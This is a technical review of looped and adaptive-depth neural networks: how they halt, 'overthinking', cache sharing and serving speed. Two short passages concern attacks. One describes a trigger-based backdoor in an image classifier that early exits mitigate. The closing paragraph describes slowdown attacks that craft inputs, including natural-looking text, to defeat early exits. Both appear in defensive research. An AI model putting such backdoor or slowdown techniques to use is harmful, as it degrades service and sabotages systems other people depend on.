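Wang and colleagues' first impression was that HRM's Sudoku grids resembled depth-first search, in which a solver tries a digit, follows its consequences and backtracks from dead ends. Such a search could produce the changes and rule violations in a grid, but other processes could too.

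Ren and Liu tested the related expectation that each segment brings the answer closer to the solution. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly from segment to segment. But on individual hard puzzles, it usually falls quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then either drops abruptly to zero or never reaches it. The smooth average is misleading because if 16 puzzles are each solved in a single jump, one at each of 16 segments, the average error falls steadily even though no single puzzle's error does.

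Ren and Liu also plotted the path of the hidden state and found four patterns. Some runs reach the solution within a few segments. Others stay near one state for a while, then jump to the solution. Some failed runs wander or oscillate, and others settle at a fixed point that decodes to a wrong grid.

These wrong fixed points attract nearby states. In one example, Ren and Liu started the network from many different states. It reached the solution in one or two segments if it started closer to the correct fixed point, but if it started closer to the wrong one, it stayed there for a long and variable time, sometimes permanently. They also counted the repeated digits in every row, column and block of the decoded grids. The count was fairly low at the wrong fixed point, rose slightly on the way to the correct one, and then fell to zero. A network that only moved towards fewer repeated digits would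 get stuck at the same wrong fixed point, although Ren and Liu do not claim that HRM minimises this count.

One analysis of HRM concludes that the model is closer to guessing than to reasoning. Its best evidence comes from combining repeated attempts at the same puzzle. Swapping every 2 and 7 in a Sudoku does not change its logic, but voting over nine copies of each puzzle with the digits relabelled in this way raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding easier puzzles to the training data and also voting across copies of the model saved at ten points in training raised it to 96.9%. Whether HRM solves a puzzle therefore depends partly on how the digits are labelled and when in training the model was saved, which would not matter to a solver working by deduction.

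"Guess and check" might describe the method better than "guessing". For these votes, Ren and Liu used the halting head at test time and discarded every run in which it never signalled a stop. The head had learned to recognise correct grids, so it acted as a check. Conventional Sudoku solvers also guess and test. The flat stretches are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the error is measured only on the decoded grid. The network could make progress in its fast state without changing any digit. The experiment with different starting states counts against this, but it covers only a two-dimensional slice of a much larger space.

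In September 2026, Rodrigues and Kang concluded instead that HRM refines a solution step by step, based on experiments that altered its states during a run. On Sudoku, setting the slow state to zero at the first segment lowered cell accuracy by 6.8 points, and doing so at the last segment lowered it by 26. Freezing the slow state after the first segment reduced accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing it around the eighth reduced it very little. Freezing the fast state had almost no effect. When they replaced the slow state with one from another puzzle, the output shifted towards that puzzle.

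These results show that the slow state carries the developing solution and affects what comes later. They do not rule out sudden jumps, because the figures are averages over puzzles and would rise gradually even if the solution to each puzzle changed suddenly.

### How far the grids can serve as an explanation

On Sudoku, HRM's visible answer is at least part of the computation, since changing the state it is decoded from changes the result. On mazes, however, Rodrigues and Kang found that replacing the fast state with one from another maze, at any segment from about the fourth on, ruined 43 to 56% of the valid paths, while replacing the slow state made little difference until the final readout. The network therefore kept the path in progress mainly in the fast state, which the readout does not decode, and could rebuild its visible answer from there.

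The training objective is another reason for caution. It scores every cell against the finished solution after every segment, but doesn't reward the network for filling cells in a logical order or leaving doubtful cells blank. A digit in an early grid may be a firm deduction or just the most probable of several candidates, and the two look the same. Showing each digit's probability would help distinguish them, but it wouldn't explain how the network arrived at those probabilities.

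A grid can stop changing and still be wrong, as happens at a false fixed point. On Sudoku, a reader can catch the error by checking the rows, columns and blocks, without knowing anything about the network. On ARC-AGI, a reader has to work out the puzzle's rule before they can check the answer.

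## Do harder inputs get more steps, and do more steps help?

A network that takes more steps on harder inputs may not need those steps, and it may still get the answer wrong. Suppose a network solves an easy maze at step 3 but doesn't stop until step 8. On a hard maze, it runs to its limit of 16 steps without finding the path. It takes more steps on the harder maze, but the extra steps don't help. The Tiny Recursive Model's halting rule would produce this pattern if a user applied it at test time.

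Researchers can record how many steps a network uses, but to find out how many it needs, they have to force it to exit at different steps and check when the answer first becomes right and whether it stays right. A network can use far more steps than it needs. *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* (2026) cites a test on Sudoku-Extreme in which a stopping rule cut the computation of a solver called EBR from 6.60 to 0.61 trillion operations per puzzle. The solver still had a success rate of 99.92% over eight attempts.

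### Depth on tasks of known difficulty

Nobody knows exactly how much computation each token in ordinary text needs. In *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) therefore used artificial tasks whose difficulty they could set. They built two versions of ANIRA, a small looped transformer with Huginn's layout. Before the first step, ANIRA-E chooses how many steps each token gets, using only the input layer's output. ANIRA-O decides after every step whether to continue, using the same exit formula as PonderNet.

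Both versions add a penalty to the prediction loss:

γ × KL(q ‖ p), where p(d) ∝ b^(−d)

Here q is a token's exit distribution, p is the prior, and d is the depth. Written out, the divergence is

KL(q ‖ p) = −H(q) + log b × (expected depth) + constant

so a value of b above 1 puts a price on every step, and b = 1 makes steps free. Nothing in the loss labels an input as easy or hard.

Both versions still took more steps on harder inputs. This meant longer expressions on MANO, the modular arithmetic task that Popescu and colleagues also used, and larger graphs on BREVO, where the model lists everything that a given node in a graph depends on. Accuracy was 94.3% on MANO and 100% on BREVO. On an artificial language called LANO, the correlation between the expected depth at each token and the number of multiplications a parser needs there was 0.65 for ANIRA-E and 0.49 for ANIRA-O. The LANO models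 had b = 1, so the pattern doesn't depend on penalizing steps.

Moosa and colleagues also examined how the number of steps ANIRA-E uses varies within an expression. MANO writes operators before their operands, so (2 × 3) + (4 − 1) becomes + × 2 3 − 4 1. When the model reaches the minus sign, it has already read everything it needs to compute 2 × 3. A formula fitted to ANIRA-E's step counts gives about five steps at the minus sign, one at the plus sign and one and a half at the 2. The formula adds 0.6 of a step for every operator in the part just completed. This is consistent with the model computing partial results as it reads, although the formula explains only 63% of the variation in the number of steps.

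### More steps without the right answer

Moosa and colleagues trained the ANIRA models on CLRS-Text, a collection of classic algorithm problems such as sorting and finding shortest paths. Its training set covers only some input sizes. The models generally used more steps on larger inputs, but their accuracy dropped sharply at every size missing from the training set, even sizes between two that it included. A model that had learned a general way to sort would not fail on a list slightly shorter than ones it can handle. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the models learned separate solutions for separate sizes.

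The result was the same on MANO. Training covered expressions with 3 to 16 operations, and accuracy fell steeply beyond 16. An ordinary transformer and a looped model with fixed depth also failed on these longer expressions. ANIRA-O's accuracy fell more slowly than the others', but was still low on the longest expressions.

PonderNet did much better on harder parity vectors, but those vectors were the same length as the ones in training. Generalizing to them may be easier than generalizing to inputs of a different size.

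On school mathematics, the number of steps was no longer linked to difficulty. Moosa and colleagues added the two depth mechanisms to a looped version of the Llama language model and trained it further on mathematical text. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, whose harder versions add one or two clauses to each problem. The table gives accuracy and the average number of steps per answer token.

| Questions | Fixed depth, 8 steps | ANIRA-E | ANIRA-O |
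|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.3% | 45.7% at 6.1 steps | 43.7% at 4.1 steps |
| One extra clause | 23.5% | 24.1% at 6.0 steps | 23.0% at 4.1 steps |
| Two extra clauses | 5.8% | 5.8% at 6.0 steps | 5.1% at 4.0 steps |

Accuracy fell sharply from the first row to the last, while depth stayed the same. A reader therefore can't use such a model's depth to measure how hard a question was for it. The result doesn't prove that the mechanisms were insensitive to difficulty, because an extra clause may require a longer written solution rather than harder individual tokens, and an average per token would not show that.

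### Choosing the depth in advance or along the way

In principle, choosing when to stop during the computation, as ANIRA-O does, is more powerful than setting the number of steps in advance, as ANIRA-E does. ANIRA-O could match any number of steps ANIRA-E sets by counting, but it can also use intermediate states that don't exist yet when ANIRA-E sets that number. On both MANO and BREVO, ANIRA-O reached the same accuracy as ANIRA-E with fewer steps.

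The depth of the two versions also depended on different things. On BREVO, Moosa and colleagues used a regression to relate the depth at each answer token to features of the graph and of the search through it, holding graph size constant. ANIRA-E's depth depended mainly on how many connections lead out of a node, which is a fixed property of the graph. ANIRA-O's depth depended on that property slightly more (a coefficient of 0.17 against 0.13), but it also increased with how deep the search had gone (0.30, against practically zero for ANIRA-E).

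The step count can reflect how the computation is going only if the model chooses its depth along the way, since a depth chosen in advance reflects how hard the input looks. The regression shows only associations, though, and on LANO the correlations between depth and difficulty were higher for the version that decides in advance.

### Longer curves, larger mazes and heart scans

Some image networks take extra steps on harder inputs, and those steps help them answer correctly. Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, combined recurrent convolutional networks with Graves's ACT. In their PathFinder task, each image contains two discs and two long curves made of dashes, and the network must tell whether both discs lie on the same curve. They trained the networks on curves of 9, 14 and 18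 dashes. Their best network, LocRNN, usually stopped after four to six steps on the shortest curves and took up to nine on curves of 24 dashes.

The table shows accuracy on curves and mazes that were harder than any in training. The training mazes measured 9×9 and 15×15. Guessing scores 50% on the curves and 0% on the mazes.

| Network and stopping rule | 21 dashes | 24 dashes | 19×19 mazes | 25×25 mazes |
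|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocRNN, ACT | 92.9% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 50.0% |
| ConvGRU, ACT | 82.6% | 74.1% | 75.1% | 46.9% |
| hConvGRU, fixed training depth | 64.2% | 58.4% | 16.2% | 5.3% |
| hConvGRU, stop when the state settles | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 21.4% |
| Residual network with shared weights, ACT | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |

The two hConvGRU rows give the most direct evidence that harder mazes need more steps. On 19×19 mazes, the network scored 16.2% when it stopped at its training depth and 50.3% when it could run until its state settled. The simplest network, in the last row, had a halting unit but learned nothing useful, so a halting unit is not enough by itself.

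On PathFinder, the networks trained by Veerabadran and colleagues took more steps on harder images than on easy ones, but no more than nine even on the longest curves. Training allowed up to 12 steps, so these results don't quite support the paper's claim that the networks solved the harder problems with more computation than they ever used in training.

*RD-ViT* (He, 2026) describes a network that outlines the parts of the heart in MRI scans and gives each patch of the image its own number of steps. Patches on the boundary between two structures got three to four steps, and uniform areas got one to two. The average fell from 2.6 to 1.4 steps during training. Boundaries are harder to label, but the step counts don't show whether those patches needed the extra steps. One could test this by stopping them after one step and measuring the loss in accuracy.

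RD-ViT can also run for more steps than in training without getting worse. The paper attributes this to guaranteed convergence, because each update multiplies the old state by factors of about 0.36. Those factors alone don't guarantee convergence, because each update also adds the output of a transformer block, as in *Looped World Models*. Convergence is guaranteed only if that block shrinks differences between states to less than 64% of their size, and the paper assumes only that the block is bounded.

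### Loops inside single layers

More steps can help with one kind of task but not another. Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, trained 12-layer language models of about 200 million parameters in which every layer can repeat itself up to three, five or seven times. They compared these models with an ordinary 12-layer model and with a 36-layer model that uses as much computation as three repeats. They measured prediction error on mathematics in bits per byte, where lower is better.

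| Model | Mathematics, error | Common sense, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, no loops | 2.163 | 47.7% |
| Up to 3 loops per layer | 1.687 | 50.1% |
| Up to 5 loops per layer | 1.737 | 50.3% |
| Up to 7 loops per layer | 1.659 | 49.8% |
| 36 layers, no loops | 1.801 | 52.3% |

Three loops cut the error on mathematics by 22% and beat the 36-layer model. Going from three loops to seven gained less than 2% more. The 36-layer model did best on common-sense questions. Frey and colleagues suggest that loops help a model use the knowledge it has stored, while common sense depends more on the stored knowledge itself, which requires more weights.

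To test this, they gave the three-loop model memory banks, which are tables of learned vectors that every layer can look up. The banks added about 10 million parameters. The best version scored 51.1% on common sense and lowered the error on mathematics to 1.616. A 36-layer model with a matching number of extra parameters still scored higher on common sense, at 53.5%.

Later layers learned to loop more than earlier ones, although the training loss didn't penalize loops. The loop counts are averages for each layer, so we can't tell from them whether harder inputs got more loops. They also reflect how the model weights its results, because each layer's output mixes the states from all its iterations.

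### How later computation loses a right answer

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, showed that extra steps can do harm, whereas in the studies above they could only waste computation. They attached six small classifiers to the middle layers of image-recognition networks, as BranchyNet had done, and compared these classifiers' predictions with the final one. They called it overthinking when an earlier classifier already had the right answer. Overthinking is wasteful if the final answer is also right, and destructive if the final answer is wrong.

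On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 95% of the images didn't need the full network. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, one network's final prediction was correct for 59% of the images, but at least one of its seven predictions was correct for 75%. So for 16% of all images, an earlier prediction was correct but the final one was wrong. In some networks, such cases made up about half of all errors.

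These numbers are somewhat too high as a measure of what the early layers can recognize, because seven predictions have more chances to be right than one. If a photograph could plausibly show a banana or an ice cream, a network whose predictions switch between the two will be right at some point. Kaya and colleagues' explanation is that early layers respond to the overall shape of an object, and later ones pick up details that can mislead. In their banana example, the first classifier relied on the shape of the fruit, while the final one relied on its exposed top and predicted "ice cream".

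### Networks that run longer than in training

Iterated networks showed overthinking when researchers ran them for more steps than in training. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained small recurrent networks on easy problems and then gave them harder ones with more steps. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 steps solved about half of 13×13 mazes with 20 steps and over 70% with 25. On prefix sums, where each output bit is the parity of all input bits so far, networks trained on 32 bits solved over 90% of longer strings given enough steps. The intermediate answers were unusually easy to follow. In a typical example with 40 bits, the first bits settled early and the last ones only at the final step, as if the network were working along the string.

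Schwarzschild and colleagues took the answer from whichever step had the highest confidence, rather than from the last step. This partly hid a problem with running such networks for many more steps. When Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) did so in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, accuracy collapsed and the changes from one state to the next grew without limit.

Bansal and colleagues made two changes. They fed the problem back in at every step, which they called recall, so that the network could not lose track of it. They also trained the network to continue from unfinished work. This progressive training runs the block for a random number of steps n without computing gradients, then for another k steps with gradients, and scores the result. The full loss is

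L = (1 − α) × L(m) + α × L(n + k)

where L(m) is the loss after a complete run of m = 30 steps and α sets the balance. Since n varies, the network can't learn to do something special at step 5, say. Huginn's training later used the same idea.

With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 steps. Networks without recall solved almost none. On 59×59 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97%, and those with recall alone solved 83%. Networks with both changes also solved 74% of 201×201 mazes. On chess puzzles, where the problem size doesn't change, networks lacking either change got much worse after about 70 steps, while those with both kept their accuracy.

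A preliminary experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests that pressure to finish early can interfere with learning a method that works on larger problems. Networks trained with a loss that penalized long runs did well on 33×33 mazes, but solved none of the 59×59 mazes and only 72% of the 512-bit strings. *DART* (2026), a recent training method in the same line of work, doesn't learn a halting rule.

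### The same end point from any start

Bansal and colleagues also swapped states between mazes. They ran a network on maze B for 50 steps, then switched the input to maze A but kept the state. With recall, the network moved to the solution of A. A network is called path independent if, for a given input, it ends up in the same state whatever state it starts from. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) centres its explanation on this property.

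Whether more steps help depends on the update rule. The rule h ← (h + 1)/2 takes a start of 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and a start of 5 to 3, 2 and 1.5. Both sequences approach 1, so an early error shrinks and more steps bring the result closer to 1. The rule h ← h + 1 keeps any early error at its original size, and its result depends on when it stops.

To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues run the network on two inputs, then run it again on each input starting from the other's final state. The score is the average cosine similarity between the old and new final states for each input, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Across several tasks, networks with high scores improved when run for more steps, while those with low scores got worse beyond the number of steps used in training. The link seems to be causal, because training with random starting states or a varying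 number of steps raised both the score and the accuracy on longer prefix sums, and training with a penalty on path independence lowered both.

A path-independent network can still be wrong, because it may reach the same wrong answer from every starting state. Path independence only ensures that a bad starting state or a noisy step doesn't change the final answer. Ren and Liu's experiment with different starting states showed that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model isn't path-independent on at least some Sudoku puzzles.

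### How InfiLoop keeps its deductions

In October 2026, Li and colleagues measured overthinking cell by cell on Sudoku-Extreme. They ran a version of the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) with attention for 72 updates of its answer, or 1,872 layers. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers and fell to 58.1% by the end. In the second half of the run, the model gave a wrong digit at least once in 20.9% of the cells it had previously got right. After the model solved a puzzle, each update at first changed its state by only 3%, but the changes then grew to 10% per update. By 36 updates after solving, the model had lost 19.7% of its complete solutions.

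Li and colleagues blame the way TRM passes on its state. The block's latest output replaces the old state completely, so one bad update can overwrite a correct deduction, and the next step has only the damaged state to work from. Their own model, InfiLoop, treats the output as a proposal z and moves only part of the way towards it:

z(t) = f(h(t−1), x)
h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t) × (z(t) − h(t−1))

The step size γ depends on a learned weight e(t), which the model computes from the proposal itself:

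γ(t) = e(t) / (β × D(t−1) + e(t))
D(t) = β × D(t−1) + e(t)

D is the total weight of past proposals, and β, about 0.44 after training, reduces the weight of older ones. If every proposal has a weight of 1, γ settles at 0.56. A proposal with a weight of 10 would then get a γ of 0.93 and almost replace the state, while one with a weight of 0.5 would get 0.39. The model needs to store only the current weighted sum and D, however long it runs.

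The weights tracked whether the grid was right. Before the model solved a puzzle, γ averaged 0.40. It jumped to 0.91 at the update that solved the puzzle, then fell to 0.56. On puzzles the model never solved, it stayed low. Training scored only the model's answers and gave no direct signal about which proposals should get high weights. In the same 72-update test, InfiLoop changed 2.4% of its correct cells to wrong values, kept every puzzle it had solved and reached 90.9%. A version that gave all proposals equal weight scored 84.1%, so simply damping the updates may account for a good part of the gain.

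InfiLoop's best result on Sudoku-Extreme is 97.9%. It scored 13.6% on ARC-AGI-2, well above both TRM's published score and the 4.6% that Li and colleagues measured when they tested a released TRM model themselves. URM, which has twice as many parameters, scored at least 16.0%. The measurements of lost cells come from Sudoku, so they don't establish that less overthinking also caused the gain on ARC-AGI-2.

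In a separate test, TRM scored 83.65% after 24,960 layers, compared with 58.1% in the first. The two tests appear to use different trained copies of the model, so the damage from overthinking may vary a lot between training runs. InfiLoop's accuracy rose only from 92.4% at 3,744 layers to 92.74% at 24,960, although Li and colleagues stress that it keeps improving beyond 20,000 layers.

### An exit has to recognise the right answer

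If further steps can turn a right answer into a wrong one, exiting early can improve accuracy as well as save computation. The gain in accuracy depends on how well the exit rule distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In Kaya and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet example, a perfect rule would have raised accuracy by 16 points, but stopping at the first sufficiently confident prediction raised it by less than two, from 58.6% to 60.4%. The network's confidence averaged about 0.3 for right answers that later layers changed to wrong ones and about 0.6 for its other right answers. A confidence threshold high enough to filter out wrong answers therefore also filters out the right answers that later layers will change.

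The same rule worked well against a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker builds into a network during training. A small white square in the corner made the network classify almost any image as a dog. The square had little effect on the first four of the six added classifiers. The fourth was still right for 87% of the altered images, while the final prediction was right for only 12%. Exiting at a confidence of 0.8 brought accuracy back to 84%, because most images left the network before the later layers could change the answer.

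Disagreement between the predictions can also help identify wrong answers. Kaya and colleagues measured it by adding up how far the final prediction differed from each earlier one. Only 5.5% of the network's wrong answers had less disagreement than its average right answer, whereas 24% had more confidence than its average right answer. Measuring disagreement this way requires the final prediction, so it can warn a user about an error but can't save computation.

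A rule that stops when the state settles could have kept many of TRM's Sudoku solutions, since the state settled within five updates of solving and TRM began to lose solutions only after nine. The rule would also stop at a wrong fixed point, or at a stable default guess such as the empty path that Veerabadran and colleagues describe in the first few steps on a maze. InfiLoop's weights might be a better signal because they depend on the content of the proposal, but Li and colleagues use them to adjust updates, not to stop the run.

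In some tasks, such as Sudoku, a separate program could check the network's answer after every step and stop at the first valid one. Most questions that people ask a language model have no such test. Bansal and colleagues avoid the need for one by training networks to keep their answer as they run more steps. These networks can safely run for a large fixed number of steps, but this gives up the computation that stopping early would save.

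## Does stopping early save time in practice?

Halving the average number of steps rarely makes a model twice as fast. A step count measures arithmetic, but a server's speed also depends on how it groups requests and how much data it moves through memory. Tokens that stop at different depths complicate both the grouping and the data movement, because servers process many tokens together and use stored results from earlier tokens to compute later ones.

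### The key-value cache

Each attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's hidden state. It compares the query with the keys of the earlier tokens and takes a weighted average of their values, giving most weight to the tokens whose keys match best. Later text never changes an earlier token's keys and values, so the server computes them once and keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache.

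A looped model normally needs separate cache entries for every step because the hidden state changes at each one. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis give the sizes for the smaller Ouro model in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*. The cache takes 192 KiB per token for one step and 768 KiB for four, so a text of 4,096 tokens takes 3 GiB at four steps.

The server first writes the entries for the prompt in a phase called prefill, which handles many prompt tokens in parallel. It then generates the answer one token at a time.

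### Four tokens and nine steps

Suppose a server generates the next token for four users at once, using a model that can run up to four steps per token. If the tokens exit after steps 1, 2, 2 and 4, they need nine steps in total instead of 16. This cuts the number of operations by 44%, which would allow a speedup of 16/9, or about 1.78 times.

The simplest server keeps all four tokens in the batch until the last one exits. It makes four passes through the shared block, the same number as without early exits, so it saves no time.

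Another server might drop the finished tokens, so that its passes process 4, 3, 1 and 1 tokens. That takes only nine steps' worth of arithmetic but may take almost as long as keeping them. In every pass, the graphics processor (GPU) must load the block's weights from memory, and with few tokens this takes longer than the arithmetic. For the smaller Ouro, Schwethelm and colleagues put this fixed time at about 5.4 milliseconds per step. The time that grows with the batch reaches that level only at about 140 tokens when the texts are short, but at fewer than ten when each text has 8,192 tokens.

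The early exits also leave gaps in the cache. The first user's token has no entries for steps 2, 3 and 4, and the two tokens that stopped at step 2 have none for steps 3 and 4, so seven of the 16 sets of entries are missing. If the first user's next token runs to step 4, it will need the previous token's entries for steps 2, 3 and 4, which were never computed.

### How long a batch waits

Wu and colleagues measured the waiting time on a 370-million-parameter looped model that runs at most eight steps. Speedups are relative to running all eight steps, and the last column gives the estimated speedup if every token ran the average number of steps.

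| Task | Average steps | Most steps for any token | Reduction in steps | Measured speedup | Speedup at the average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating 1 text | 2.59 | 5 | 3.1× | 2.08× | 2.17× |
| Generating 32 texts | 2.48 | 6 | 3.2× | 1.62× | 2.25× |
| Reading a 2,048-token prompt | 2.93 | 6 | 2.7× | 1.18× | 1.96× |

When the model generates a single text, no token has to wait for others, so the exit rule achieves nearly all the available speedup. The rule works least well on prompts, because at least one of the 2,048 tokens almost always needs many steps and the others must wait for it.

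Even without waiting, running time falls proportionally less than the number of steps. Running one step instead of eight made the models only about three times faster, because the input and output layers run once for every token however many steps are used.

Batching nearly cancels the saving from Ouro's own gate. At a threshold that preserves prediction quality, tokens in the 2.6-billion-parameter model skip about a tenth of their steps, but a batch of 32 skips only about 1% because it must wait for its slowest token. Both figures are step counts, not measured running times.

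### Replacing finished tokens

Continuous depth batching forms a new batch after every step instead of after every token. *Relaxed Recursive Transformers* (2024) estimated that models using it could generate text up to 2.66 times as fast as ordinary transformers. That estimate comes from a simulation in which each token exits at the first step whose prediction matches the final one. A real exit rule can't do this, because the final prediction isn't available until every step has run.

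Schwethelm and colleagues built the first complete implementation. When a token exits, their scheduler does the following:

1. It takes the token out of the batch and runs the output layers, which give the next token of that text.
2. It runs the input layers on this new token.
3. It puts the new token in the free place, where it takes its first step while its neighbours take their third or fourth.

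When a text is complete, a new request can take its place in the batch after prefill. Tokens at different steps can share a pass because every step uses the same weights. In an ordinary transformer, a token at layer 5 and another at layer 20 need different weights.

In one run of Ouro with 64 places in the batch, a single token exited at step 2. In the next pass, the token that replaced it went through step 1 while the other 63 went through step 3, and 29 of those 63 exited. The pass after that combined 29 tokens at step 1, one at step 2 and 34 at step 4, so the batch stayed full. With full batches, the four tokens in the earlier example would take the equivalent of 2.25 passes instead of four.

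Refilling works less well for Huginn, which has half of its stored layers outside the repeated core. Running those layers for only a few tokens wastes time, so the scheduler can wait until several tokens have exited before refilling. But for Huginn, it usually worked better to let the batch shrink than to refill it.

### Deciding one step ahead

The CPU prepares each batch and the GPU runs it. With an ordinary gate, the CPU can't determine which tokens exit after step 2 until that step has finished, so the GPU sits idle while the CPU assembles the next batch.

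A lookahead gate uses the state after step 1 to predict whether the token should exit after step 2, so the processor can prepare the following batch while step 2 is still running. Schwethelm and colleagues trained this gate to imitate Ouro's own gate one step in advance, without changing the language model. The GPU's idle time fell almost to zero, and accuracy stayed about the same.

The drawback is that no token can exit before step 2. In the four-token example, the exits move to steps 2, 2, 2 and 4, and the highest possible speedup drops from 1.78 to 1.6. This reduces the speedup little on Ouro, whose tokens hardly ever exit at step 1 anyway.

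A pre-loop gate predicts the exit before the first step, which would give the scheduler even more time, but it did not perform well. Neither did the Mixture-of-Recursions router that fixed each token's depth at the start. Schwethelm and colleagues suggest using an early prediction only to find the tokens that need a single step, and using lookahead decisions for the rest.

Huginn has no trained gate, so each token exited when its hidden state changed little between steps. Delaying the exit decision by one step required a new threshold but did not reduce accuracy. With this delay, the earliest possible exit is step 3.

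### Accuracy and measured throughput

Like Ouro, Huginn was more accurate on GSM8K when its depth varied than when every problem got the same number of steps, for the same average depth. Ouro solved 78% of the problems with all four steps, and its accuracy stayed close to that down to an average of about 2.5. Huginn solved 31 to 33% with 16 steps, the maximum in these tests, and its accuracy stayed close to that down to an average of about 8. Judged by the number of operations, those averages would make Ouro about 1.6 times as fast and Huginn about 1.9 times as fast.

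Schwethelm and colleagues measured throughput, in tokens generated per second, on short instructions, chats and long articles. At their chosen exit thresholds, Ouro with refilling was 1.32 to 1.53 times as fast as at full depth, and Huginn without refilling was 1.30 to 1.37 times as fast. The scheduler achieved 96 to 99% of the estimated maximum for Ouro and 83 to 96% for Huginn. These maximums account for prefill, which ran at full depth and took 4 to 36% of the GPU's time.

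The accuracy and speed figures come from separate runs. For the speed tests, the server replayed exits recorded in advance and made each answer as long as a reference answer. It also kept only one set of cache entries per token, shared by all steps. With that cache, the released Ouro model solves 0.2% of GSM8K problems. The Ouro speedups therefore show how well the scheduler works, but a user could not get both those speedups and Ouro's normal accuracy in this configuration. Huginn still works with the shared cache, so its smaller speedup is the better guide to what early exits can save today.

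*SwiftLoop* (2026) reports larger measured speedups on a different kind of model, which reasons in a series of hidden states instead of written text. On three sets of arithmetic problems, early stopping made a 1-billion-parameter model run 1.76 to 2.48 times as fast. The model froze 51 to 76% of its hidden reasoning positions immediately after initialisation, so it could skip unusually many steps.

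### Filling the gaps in the cache

Leaving cache entries missing makes predictions worse. When Wu and colleagues hid the missing entries, their early-exit models did 0.03 to 0.04 bits per byte worse than a looped model that ran about the same number of steps for every token. When they instead filled each gap with the token's last computed entries, the early-exit models did about 0.02 bits per byte better than the looped model. Filling the gaps took no measurable time.

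Ragged KV, described in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, does the same for Ouro. The server stores a pointer to the last computed entries instead of copying them, so the memory needed falls in proportion to the average depth. The saving of up to 30% is in operations and memory. Even if time also fell by 30%, the speedup would be 1.43×.

### Keeping only the final step's entries

A server can save more memory by caching only the keys and values from each token's final step and having later tokens attend to them at every step. This suits a model whose states settle at a fixed point, because further steps then leave the keys and values unchanged. The final state can therefore replace the intermediate ones, as in deep equilibrium models.

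The early steps are harder to replace. During training, a token at step 1 reads what earlier tokens computed at their own step 1, but with a shared cache it reads their final entries. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* that this difference vanishes in the limit. The main conditions are that the earlier tokens' entries settle and that the update is a contraction, so each further step shrinks the early error.

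The models have one input layer, two repeated layers and one output layer. With five steps, a full cache holds 1 + 2 × 5 + 1 = 12 sets of entries per token, while a cache shared across steps holds four, a third as many. Sharing the cache lowered average benchmark accuracy by at most 0.4 points in models trained with a learned range of depths. But it lowered GSM8K accuracy from 50.6% to 21.2% in a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was always trained with five steps.

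Huang and colleagues also reduced prefill time by training a small network to predict the final state directly. This made prefill on long prompts 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast and lowered average accuracy by 1.0 to 4.5 points. Running the original model for two steps during prefill took about the same time and was slightly less accurate.

Schwethelm and colleagues tested cache sharing on the released Ouro and Huginn models at fixed depth. They reported memory use for a text of 4,096 tokens and accuracy on GSM8K.

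| Cache entries | Ouro, 4 steps | Huginn, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for every step | 3.00 GiB, 78.1% | 5.48 GiB, 30.9% |
| First step separate, the rest shared | 1.50 GiB, 72.4% | 0.97 GiB, 32.8% |
| One set for all steps | 0.75 GiB, 0.2% | 0.64 GiB, 32.5% |

Zhu and colleagues had reported almost no loss for Ouro with one shared set of cache entries. They shared entries only for generated tokens and kept the full cache for the prompt, which may explain part of the disagreement.

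A looped model can settle at a fixed point and still perform worse with a shared cache. In *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing*, Prairie, Ryan and colleagues (2026) tested Parcae, a family of looped models trained with random depths. The two smaller models worked as well with a shared cache as with a full one, but the two larger ones, with 770 million and 1.3 billion parameters, lost 3.9 and 7.4 points on a set of benchmarks. Their states still settled, though at a different point than with the full cache. Keeping separate cache entries for one layer at the first step restored their predictions.

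Ouro's recovery with a separate first step fits this pattern, as does a result in *LoopKV* (2026). In that result, 21 of 24 layers could read the final entries with little penalty at the third step, but none could at the first.

### Where the rest of the time goes

A smaller cache saves time mainly when memory limits how many requests a server can handle at once. Prairie and colleagues found that sharing raised throughput by up to 23.6% in a simulation of a server with little memory processing long texts.

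Even at fixed depth, speed can depend more on the software than on the arithmetic. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?*, examined an open-source server for looped models. For each Huginn token, the server reserved 256 cache slots but never used 124 of them, because the layers outside the core run only once. The wasted memory kept throughput near 65 tokens per second, no matter how many requests arrived. On Ouro, each token required 5,689 separate GPU operations, most of them tiny. Merging the small operations made generation 1.11 to 1.59 times as fast without changing any of the 1,014 test outputs.

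With all the improvements but no early exits, Huginn ran 1.77 to 3.16 times as fast as before. These gains are larger than those from continuous depth batching, but they were measured against a less efficient server, so the two are not directly comparable.

### Inputs that force full depth

When the amount of computation depends on the input, an attacker can design inputs that use as much of it as possible. *A Panda?* (2020) introduced DeepSloth, an attack that makes imperceptible changes to the inputs of networks with exits at several layers. An attacker with full access to the network could remove the entire computational saving, and training on altered inputs, a standard defence, did not help. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023) extended the idea to language models, using natural-looking text that bypasses the early exits.

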